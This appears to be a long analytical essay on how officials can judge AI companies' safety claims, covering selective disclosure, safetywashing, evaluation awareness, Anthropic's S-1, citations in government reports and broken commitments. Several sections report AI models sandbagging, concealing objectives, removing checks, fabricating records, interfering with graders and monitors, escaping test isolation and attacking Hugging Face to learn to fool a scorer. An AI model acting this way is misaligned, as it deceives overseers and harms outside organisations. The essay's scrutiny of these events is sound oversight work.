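AI developers also have some unusual reasons to sound alarmed. Warnings can advertise a model's power, attract recruits who share the concern, and build support for rules that an established company can afford more easily than its challengers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a programmer critical of AI companies, makes this last point about Amodei's proposals. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford the testing, embedded evaluators and waiting period he wants, but a company trying to reach the frontier would pay the same with a fraction of the money.

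This shows who would benefit from the rules, but not why Amodei proposed them. The post also points out that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly appeared close to product launches and financing events, though it acknowledges that it cannot prove anyone timed them. The pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the post lists two sets of model releases, the public S-1 and the stock market listing between 22 September and 19 November, and any date in that period falls within 17 days of one of them.

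Developers have incentives both to overstate and to understate the risks of AI, so an official cannot discount everything a developer says by a fixed amount. A developer could exaggerate the dangers of AI in general and the quality of its own safety work in the same speech.

### What silence reveals

If outsiders can repeat a test, a company can't easily fake a good score, though it can still withhold a bad one. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that withholding it may then be pointless. Suppose several developers each run the same test for deception, with scores from 0 to 100, and everyone knows they have run it. If none of them published, officials would assume an average score of 50, so developers above 50 would publish. Officials would then expect the rest to average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with the worst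 possible score has no reason to publish.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this breaks down if the listener does not know whether the company has a result. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a developer has run the test. Developers with scores below about 33 then stay silent. Out of 100 developers, 25 have no score, and another 25 (a third of the 75 that ran the test) are hiding one. Officials would expect the first group to average 50 and the second about 17, so they estimate about 33 for any silent developer, and a developer with a lower score does better by not disclosing it.

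If the chance that a developer has run the test rises to 96%, the cut-off for disclosure falls to about 17. A rule that required developers to run the test, but not to publish the result, would therefore lead them to disclose more bad results, provided everyone knew that they had complied.

A company's silence about alignment is informative only in some cases. Officials expect a system card with each major model, and they can notice when it omits a test that earlier cards included. But they usually can't tell which alignment methods a company has tried, so they learn almost nothing from its silence about the ones that failed.

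### One success out of five

Selective publication can also make a true result misleading. In an invented example, a new alignment method has a 50% chance of working. The AI model has an 80% chance of passing each test if the method works and a 40% chance if it doesn't.

Suppose the company names one test in advance, runs it and reports a pass. The probability that the method works is then

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 67%.

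Now suppose that the company runs five independent tests and publishes one pass, whichever test it came from. An official who knows about this practice learns only that the method did not fail all five. The probability of at least one pass is 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.99968 if the method works and 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92224 if it does not, so the probability that it works is

(0.5 × 0.99968) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99968 + 0.5 × 0.92224) = 0.49984 ÷ 0.96096 ≈ 52%.

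The pass is genuine in both cases, but in the second it has raised the estimate by only two points. An official who didn't know about the other four tests would still believe 67%. The full record would have been much more informative:

| Passes out of five | Probability that the method works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 5 | 97% |

The company's announcement would look the same for every row except the first. If the company had passed only one test, the complete results would be strong evidence against the method it was promoting.

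Real tests are rarely independent. If all five always gave the same result, they would be equivalent to one test, and 67% would be correct. The calculation also applies to alarming findings, since a developer could try many scenarios and publish the one in which its model behaved worst.

### When capability passes for safety

Safetywashing is presenting work as progress on safety when it shows little or none. Richard Ren and colleagues used the term more narrowly in *Safetywashing* (2024), for misrepresenting improvements in capability as advances in safety. They found that, across dozens of models, scores on many safety tests correlated strongly with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore train a bigger model, score higher on these tests and announce progress on safety without having done any work on alignment.

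The improvement might still be real, since a more capable model may give fewer wrong answers about medicine, which makes it safer in that respect. But this would probably have happened without the company's safety research, so it is poor evidence that the research is succeeding. Ren and colleagues proposed that safety research should aim at goals that can be measured separately from general capability. If models of a certain capability usually score 80 on a safety test and a company's new model of that capability scores 82, only the extra two points need a further explanation. The study established that companies could safetywash in this way, but it did not establish that any particular company had done so.

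Since 2024, evaluation awareness (models recognising when they are being tested) has made safety scores harder to interpret, and the error can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cited in an account of how it measures alignment. They compared six models' results on a test called "Respecting Warnings" with the models' behaviour in similar situations, using anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

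A possible reason is that the models misjudged what the test measured. When a model worked out that it was supposed to respect warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. A developer might therefore raise a model's score by making the test's purpose easier to guess, without changing how the model behaves for customers.

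A company would also be glad to publish a study like this, since it suggests that OpenAI's models behave better in practice than in the laboratory. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledged that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately and that six models were a small sample. In the same account, however, OpenAI reported less welcome findings from AI agents that it uses to search for faults. The agents caught models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to share more of these results, but has not shown how many audits it ran to find them.

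### What Anthropic told investors

A company that is about to sell shares wants investors to buy them, but investors can sue if it hides a material problem in its registration statement. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) can therefore serve as a check on what the company tells everyone else. Anthropic filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

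Much of the attention went to the length of the risk section in Anthropic's S-1. It runs to 93 pages, while a typical one has between 30 and 50, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic's S-1 Packs in More Than 90 Pages of Risk Factors* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that the earlier confidential draft had 80 pages of risks and only 48 about the business. The extra pages are not a sign that Anthropic had become more worried, because the whole document grew from 261 pages to 335 and the share devoted to risks fell slightly, from 31% to 28%.

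The passages on measuring alignment are more useful. In the draft, Anthropic called models' possible awareness of its tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the public filing, it wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company also admitted its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

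Anthropic had already told the public much of this in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The differences are mostly in the confidence it expressed and the reasons it gave.

| Subject | Public statements by Anthropic or Amodei | Anthropic's S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe | The ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
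| Hidden misalignment | Severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not found is "very unlikely" | Models have become better at concealing misaligned objectives |
| Human extinction | Amodei put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Delay to training | At least six weeks, for security and alignment | More than a month, to protect the model's weights from theft |

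In the August report, Anthropic committed itself to a judgement, "very unlikely", that outsiders can criticise. It gave four arguments, each of which reached only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one only if they do not share a weakness. Two of these relied on Anthropic's assessment of the models' alignment and on its experience with earlier models, and unnoticed evaluation awareness could undermine both. Anthropic listed that possibility among the report's limitations. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* adds that Anthropic also warned about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

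The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Two months later, Anthropic told investors that AI systems assigned to assess other models had themselves shown misaligned behaviour. Claude's review may still contain good criticism, but officials should not count it as an independent check.

The commentator Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in its S-1. In his view, the company wanted credit for an important mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. It mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and it treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He also noticed that Anthropic's business plan depends on recursive self-improvement (using AI to build more capable AI), and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. But CBS News reports that Anthropic also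 warns investors, in the S-1's risk factors, that this process could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate" and could produce new models too quickly for the company to evaluate them.

The usual objection to reading much into risk factors is that lawyers write them defensively, so a company that put the chance of extinction at one in a million could have printed the same sentence as one that put it at one in four. This also weakens Mowshowitz's argument, because these documents normally have a restrained tone.

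Statements about the past are harder to dismiss as boilerplate. Anthropic reported in the S-1 that models, including its own, had been involved in attempts to interfere with the systems used to grade or oversee them. It also reported that four models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* calls these test failures "previously undisclosed", but they closely resemble the cybersecurity incidents Anthropic had described in posts on 30 July and 9 September. Here, legal liability seems to have made the company repeat what it had already published rather than reveal anything new.

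The training delay may be an exception. Five weeks before Amodei announced a delay in his November essay, Anthropic disclosed in its S-1 that it had "recently" decided to postpone pretraining a new frontier model. Tech Trenches treats the two announcements as one decision, presented to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership on safety. This is plausible, since both delays concern the start of pretraining and are similar in length, but the stated reasons differ. In the S-1, Anthropic mentioned only the theft of weights and other intellectual property. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that alignment had become a second reason by the end of November. Anthropic may have added work on alignment to a delay it had planned for security, or there may have been two delays. Until the company clarifies this, an official should count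 the announcements as one piece of evidence.

Tech Trenches also notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. It still believes that some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and it would have given the same claim less weight in an essay.

A leaked draft bill is a clearer case of Anthropic giving different audiences different messages. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been pitching the bill to Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on disclosing risks. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly proposed a government agency with power to block models and a federal law that left states free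 to go further. Two days after the full draft surfaced, or possibly two days after the first report, an Anthropic policy lead had said the company would revise the language on state laws. The company may have changed its position in response to criticism, but officials who received the draft had seen a weaker proposal than the public did.

### Research that companies held back

The public knows of few cases in which a developer suppressed a finding about alignment. This is only weak evidence that suppression is rare, because outsiders seldom learn about papers that were never published.

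In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. A current employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked research showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind responded that the company did not block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely published such work. If the employee was right, DeepMind suppressed findings that would have embarrassed a competitor as well as Google, so an official could not correct for the missing papers by assuming that they were all bad news about Gemini.

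Companies can also withhold the evidence behind a report that they allow others to publish. Tech Trenches says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November study of how fast the company was improving its models. Readers who see a redaction at least know that something is missing, but they can't tell whether it is bad news or a trade secret. Grossman and Milgrom's argument works only if a company has no innocent reason to withhold a result, and AI developers often have one.

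Other disclosures are public but easy to miss. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions, ASL-4, by the time it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully keeping that promise. The policy's main list of changes did not mention dropping the commitment, though a marked-up document linked from the same page did. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy defined the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but pointed out that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing.

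Sometimes a company explains what it is leaving out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each agency and briefed the White House, so some officials, unlike the public, could ask for the missing details.

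Anthropic presented the post as part of an effort to report on its models' behaviour more often, in addition to the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. A regular schedule makes a missing report easier to notice, but it doesn't help anyone spot an incident that the company left out of a report published on time.

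## How does developers' research enter government documents?

Officials give more weight to a company's finding once it appears in a government report or an international scientific review. It can get there when the writers cite it, when company staff comment on a draft or answer a public consultation, or when a regulator turns the company's safety procedures into a standard. Readers can normally trace only the citations.

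*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), which covers policy documents on all topics, found that only 4.7% of government documents referred to any scholarly work. It found that 7.4% referred to another policy document, so some research may reach officials indirectly, through other policy documents.

### A count of citations on alignment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* marks industry-affiliated references with an asterisk, which makes its use of developers' research unusually easy to check. A reference gets an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with one.

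The count below covers three passages on preventing or detecting misalignment. It includes each work cited in the running text, once per passage, and leaves out tables and boxes.

| Passage | Works cited | Marked as industry | Companies named in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models with human feedback | 31 | 10 | None |
| Reducing the risk of losing control of AI | 21 | 5 | None |
| Interpretability | 4 | 2 | Anthropic, for one of the two |

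One work appears in two passages, so there are 55 distinct works, of which 17 (31%) have an asterisk. The true share is somewhat higher, because at least two papers written mostly by Anthropic staff lack the mark, including one on the method behind the company's 2025 demonstration of how Claude reaches an answer. Adding these two brings the share to 35%.

The result also depends on what counts as a developer's work. A survey of open problems in interpretability has no asterisk because only a minority of its authors are from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If one author from a developer were enough, three of the four interpretability works would count. The reference list alone is not enough to apply that rule to all 55 works, because it shortens long lists of authors and omits their employers.

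About a third is a substantial share, but it does not suggest that the report mainly repeats companies' findings. Industry's share is larger on some subjects, such as using AI to help people judge a model's answers, where five of the nine works have an asterisk. Bengio and colleagues add that the public does not know how far developers use these methods to train their most advanced models, which only the companies could reveal.

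Peer review is a poor way to separate company research from other research. In the passages on control and interpretability, at least six of the 25 works appeared in a journal or at a refereed conference, and none of those six has an asterisk. But ten of the 17 works from outside the companies were also preprints, papers that researchers post before any journal has reviewed them, though some may have passed review later. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025) found that the share of American papers on AI and policy citing at least one preprint rose from 3% in 2015 to 38% in 2024. An official who ignored unreviewed work would miss much of the recent academic research as well as the companies' research.

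Similar counts are harder to make for other documents. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has no bibliography, and the European Union's code of practice consists of commitments rather than a review of research. California's report on frontier AI and the reports of the Congressional Research Service and the GAO cite research but don't mark which sources come from industry, so counting those sources would require looking up each author's employer.

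### Following one result back to its source

In the interpretability passage, Bengio and colleagues describe a "proof of concept" in which tools for analysing a model's internal computation helped evaluators identify harmful behaviour. They attribute it only to "researchers", but the source is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. The proof of concept appears to be the exercise with a planted flaw that Amodei mentioned in his April 2025 essay.

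Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams that did not know this then investigated the model. Three worked out what it was doing, using interpretability tools, tests of its behaviour and searches through its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

The official text keeps the most important qualification, that this was a proof of concept. Bengio and colleagues also usefully add their own judgement that such methods are not yet common or known to be competitive with other ways of evaluating a model. However, they leave out that the researchers had planted the fault and that the successful teams had access to the training data. A legislator could easily conclude that interpretability tools alone had found a fault nobody knew about.

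Bengio and colleagues then write that Anthropic has begun to study models' awareness of their situation by analysing their internals, and they cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They omit the finding that the model misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. They warn elsewhere that models can tell tests from real use, but an official would not learn about this experiment from the passage.

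### Who writes and reviews official reports

The report lists none of its writers as working for a frontier developer, and the writing team had full discretion over the content. Developers did review it, and the 18 industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list of civil society organisations that reviewed it is longer. A separate list of informal reviewers does not give affiliations, but it includes James Manyika of Google and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind.

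A company reviewing a draft is well placed to correct mistakes about its own model, but it may also ask the writers to soften criticism. The writers considered reviewers' comments and incorporated them "where appropriate", so readers know which companies commented but not what changed as a result. Publishing the comments would let readers judge whether companies were correcting mistakes or softening criticism.

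Listed affiliations can also be incomplete. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists contributors mainly under universities such as Stanford and Berkeley. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an earlier policy paper, also led by Bommasani, and found that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. They included a vice president at Meta, as well as Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, who co-founded the smaller AI companies World Labs and Together.ai respectively. Li and Liang also co-wrote the California report. An author listed under a university may therefore still have a financial stake in AI, though this does not show that any company influenced the report.

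### What companies submit to consultations

Companies can also send evidence directly to the officials drafting a policy. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. They looked for signs of "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision by supplying large amounts of technical material.

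In comments of the same length, businesses provided less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. All groups cited themselves, but a small number of organisations accounted for over half of these self-citations.

This is the best available evidence on who supplies research to American officials working on AI, but it has limits. The "business" category includes many companies that do not develop AI models. Tran and colleagues also excluded reports attached to comments, so they would have missed a system card that a developer sent as an appendix. They measured what research officials received, not whether officials used it, and even a citation by an agency does not prove influence. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments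 came with no change to the rule's binding text. Agencies may cite a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it.

A company can also comment through a coalition. The California working group asked for feedback on its March 2025 draft before issuing the final version in June, as Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) notes. The AI Alliance responded with *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. IBM and Meta founded the Alliance, but a reader couldn't tell that from its name.

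### Who put interpretability in the Action Plan?

In January 2025 President Trump gave his administration 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. The government received over 8,000 comments, according to a newsletter by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published theirs. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has a section called "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". An encyclopedia article, *AI Action Plan*, summarises the section's main proposal as a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in collaboration with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the government's main AI testing body.

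The newsletter's summary of the three companies' comments does not mention interpretability. It describes requests for government investment in AI, arguments about China and, from OpenAI and Google, opposition to state-level restrictions. This is only weak evidence that the companies did not ask for interpretability, since a short summary could have left it out. Anthropic may still have influenced the plan's treatment of interpretability. It is well known for research on the subject, and Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability* after the consultation closed and before the plan came out.

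Other people did ask for support for interpretability research. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) devoted their whole submission, *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, to the subject. They asked for sustained funding, computing power from three federal departments and agencies, and a working group on "Interpretability and Control" standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The plan also pairs "interpretability" with "control", and it gives a role to CAISI, which is part of NIST.

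The match is suggestive but too general to identify a source. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, had also called for government work on interpretability, and DARPA had run a programme on explainable AI years earlier. Bau and colleagues' most distinctive request was for a technical standard that would let researchers inspect the computations inside a company's model without copying the model. The interpretability section does not include this standard, whose adoption would have been much stronger evidence of their influence.

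The academics' submission includes a notice that the government may reuse its contents "without attribution". The government asked respondents to include this wording, so officials could have copied a passage from a professor or a company without citing it. The academics' request matches the section at least as well as anything known about the companies' comments, and both may have contributed. Earlier drafts of the plan and records of meetings would be better evidence of who influenced the section.

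The academic explanation also involves experts who had a stake in their advice. Bau directs the research facility he wanted the government to fund. One co-author is chief scientist of a company that develops interpretability tools, and another co-founded Transluce, which contracts with AI developers to audit their models. Bau and his co-authors told the government that with the right tools, "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". In the same month, Anthropic's researchers reported that they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An official who preferred the outside experts for their independence would have heard a more optimistic account than Anthropic's.

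*America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an American Enterprise Institute article about the plan, begins its explanation of why AI is hard to understand with a quotation from an Anthropic blog post. The article names the company, so readers can at least take the source into account.

### From company policies to standards

Governments can adopt a company's procedures without citing any of its research. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the "prototype" that Kaplan offered senators. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies had published or updated similar documents by 2025, and that a few jurisdictions are starting to make some of these practices legal requirements. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU code commits its signatories to writing one.

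The resemblance does not prove that officials copied the companies, and independent experts drafted the EU code. But officials had few other working examples to learn from, and a rule is easier to enforce if companies already know how to follow it. The regulator may end up checking whether a developer kept its own promises rather than whether those promises were good enough. If a developer decides which test result would count as dangerous, it can comply fully with a threshold that is too lenient.

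### When citing a developer becomes circular

Writers of government reports sometimes have good reason to cite a developer, because nobody else could have run the experiment. Outsiders could not have dampened the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its weights, which they do not have. Bau and colleagues complained in 2025 that interpretability research on reasoning models had concentrated on China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave researchers no access to the internals of its models. If a report excluded company research, officials would learn less about the models that Americans use most. But the companies' control over access also prevents anyone else from checking the results, so report writers should name the company and say whether anyone has repeated the experiment.

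Citation becomes circular when a company supports a claim by citing an official report that relies on the company's own work. Suppose Anthropic told a committee that an international review guided by over 100 experts had found that interpretability tools can help detect harmful behaviour. Anthropic's claim and the review's finding would both depend on the same Anthropic exercise, in which four teams searched a model for a planted fault, but the committee might count them as two separate sources.

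It would be different if Anthropic cited the reviewers' conclusion that these tools are not yet known to be competitive with other methods. The reviewers reached that conclusion by comparing evidence, so it adds to what the original experiment showed.

Official reports also cite one another. The 2026 safety report cites its own 2025 edition and the California report, and Bommasani and Singer worked on both the California report and the 2026 report. This isn't improper, because few people know the subject well. But an official who finds the same claim in all three reports should check whether it comes from several experiments or only one.

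## How have companies' safety statements held up against later events?

Officials can now compare some of AI companies' public statements about safety with what happened later. Several have held up badly, though few were plainly false when the company made them. More often, a company set a target it is unlikely to reach, changed a policy it had described to legislators, or disclosed an incident late. If a company deliberately makes a false statement, officials have reason to doubt everything else it says, but a missed target mainly gives them reason to doubt its forecasts.

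### OpenAI's four-year goal

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The company was optimistic but wrote that it was "not guaranteed to succeed". It also said that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had done so.

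Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview. That date has not arrived, but the team lasted only ten months. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reports that OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned, and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. In September 2026, ten months before the deadline, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. OpenAI now looks very unlikely to meet the goal.

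OpenAI had also promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to that much and that executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more. They spoke anonymously, but Leike said under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

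Whether OpenAI broke this promise depends on how one reads it. The company pledged 20% of its existing computing power "over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether this meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which it expected many teams to work on, so it could count work done elsewhere in the company. On the loosest reading, it still has until July 2027 to keep the promise. A legislator who heard the promise in 2023 would probably have expected much more than that reading requires.

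After Leike's criticism, Altman and Brockman described a different approach, with more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical methods for future ones. There may have been good reasons for this change of policy, but it meant that OpenAI's 2023 announcement no longer described how the company was working on alignment.

Outsiders learned about the shortage of computing power mainly from current and former staff, who took a risk by talking. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was fixing its paperwork.

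### Promises to the White House

In the same month, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of their AI. Nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done to meet the commitments.

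They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company let outsiders try to make its models misbehave. They then looked for answers in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
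| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was about 53%. A company failed a question if it had not published enough evidence, although only one of the eight commitments required it to publish anything. Apple also signed at least ten months after the others. The average therefore does not show that companies broke almost half of their promises.

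The scores can also be too generous. Companies that make no audio or images automatically passed the questions about labelling such content. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a step in the right direction even if the company's other actions undermined it. They excluded press reports, so the allegations about Superalignment's computing power could not count against OpenAI.

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which customers want to hear about, but OpenAI did not get the point for reporting its models' limitations, even though it had the highest overall score. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

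Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average score of 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9%, but the company scores they describe average 17%.) Secrecy about security is partly justified, since details of a company's defences could help a thief. However, at least one company published enough to pass each of the three questions on this subject, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

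Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the commitments themselves. Nobody had the job of monitoring them, and many were vague. A promise to "empower" safety teams, for example, is very hard to break. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show compliance, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months.

### The pledge to pause

Kaplan told senators in 2023 about the implicit promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

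The old pledge was valuable to officials because it did not depend on what Anthropic's rivals were doing, and Anthropic gave it up as competition made it harder to keep. The argument for this change is serious, since a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on, but Anthropic also had rivals in 2023.

Kaplan's description of the policy was accurate when he wrote it, but the policy has since changed. His statement remains in the public record, and an official who reads it today could easily rely on a promise that no longer exists.

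Anthropic was still willing to slow down after it dropped the pledge, and in November it decided to delay its next model. But that delay was at its leaders' discretion, whereas the pledge was a written rule that outsiders could have checked the company's conduct against.

### "Very low" and "low"

Developers also publish judgements about how risky each model is. Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low" in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, then one step higher, "low", in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5.

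The two cards cover different models, so the second rating does not show that the first was wrong. "Low" and "very low" have no standard numerical meaning, so the ratings also don't show how much the risk grew. A change from one to the other could reflect a more capable model, new evidence of misbehaviour or greater caution among the people writing the card, and officials should ask which.

Such ratings are also hard to check against events. Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" means a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in a year and "low" means 1 in 100. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 99.9% under the first rating and 99% under the second. Such a year would favour "very low" by a factor of only 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009, so an official would learn almost nothing from it about which rating was right.

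Smaller failures are more informative because they happen more often. On 30 July, the same month as the Opus 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. An official could ask whether the people who rated Opus 5 knew about the break-ins when they rated it, and whether they would have expected them. If a developer also predicted how often its models would cause such incidents, outsiders could compare its forecasts with the results.

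### When OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack

Of these incidents, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has the most detailed public timeline. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, as described by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The date testing resumed comes from CyberScoop.

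| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity; staff trace it to the message board but decide not to stop the test |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes testing after an interruption |
| 8–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face, most intensely from 11 July |
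| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An internal tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the message board at a security conference |
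| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, including the missed warnings |

OpenAI went public quickly, one day after finding evidence that its agents were responsible for the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the attack itself, but most of those ten days passed before OpenAI realised what had happened, so the delay was a failure of monitoring more than of candour. OpenAI was much slower to reveal that its staff had seen agents breaking the rules in May, which did not become public until three months later. It acknowledged in its report that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

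SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents begins when a developer discovers the incident. A company with poor monitoring may discover few of its incidents in time, and so comply fully while telling officials very little.

### How OpenAI's first account changed

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote, in findings it called preliminary, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test. It was probably wrong about the reason. Outside investigators later concluded that the agents could already produce answers and had broken in mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. There is no sign that OpenAI knew this in July. The correction matters for alignment because an agent that tries to deceive the system checking its work is harder to supervise than one that looks up answers.

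OpenAI also wrote that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". It explained in the same post how the models had escaped, so readers could tell that the isolation had failed. But it did not mention that staff had already seen agents reach the internet in May, so readers would probably have thought that the July escape was the first.

A week later, OpenAI added that it had found no other activity of the same severity or scale. In August it reported that agents had also gained administrator-level access to part of its own cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. In late September it disclosed unexpected interactions with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An official who took the July statement to mean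 that the rest of the agents' activity was minor would have been misled, though the later disclosures do not clearly contradict it. The statement covered only what the review had found so far and may have referred only to outside systems.

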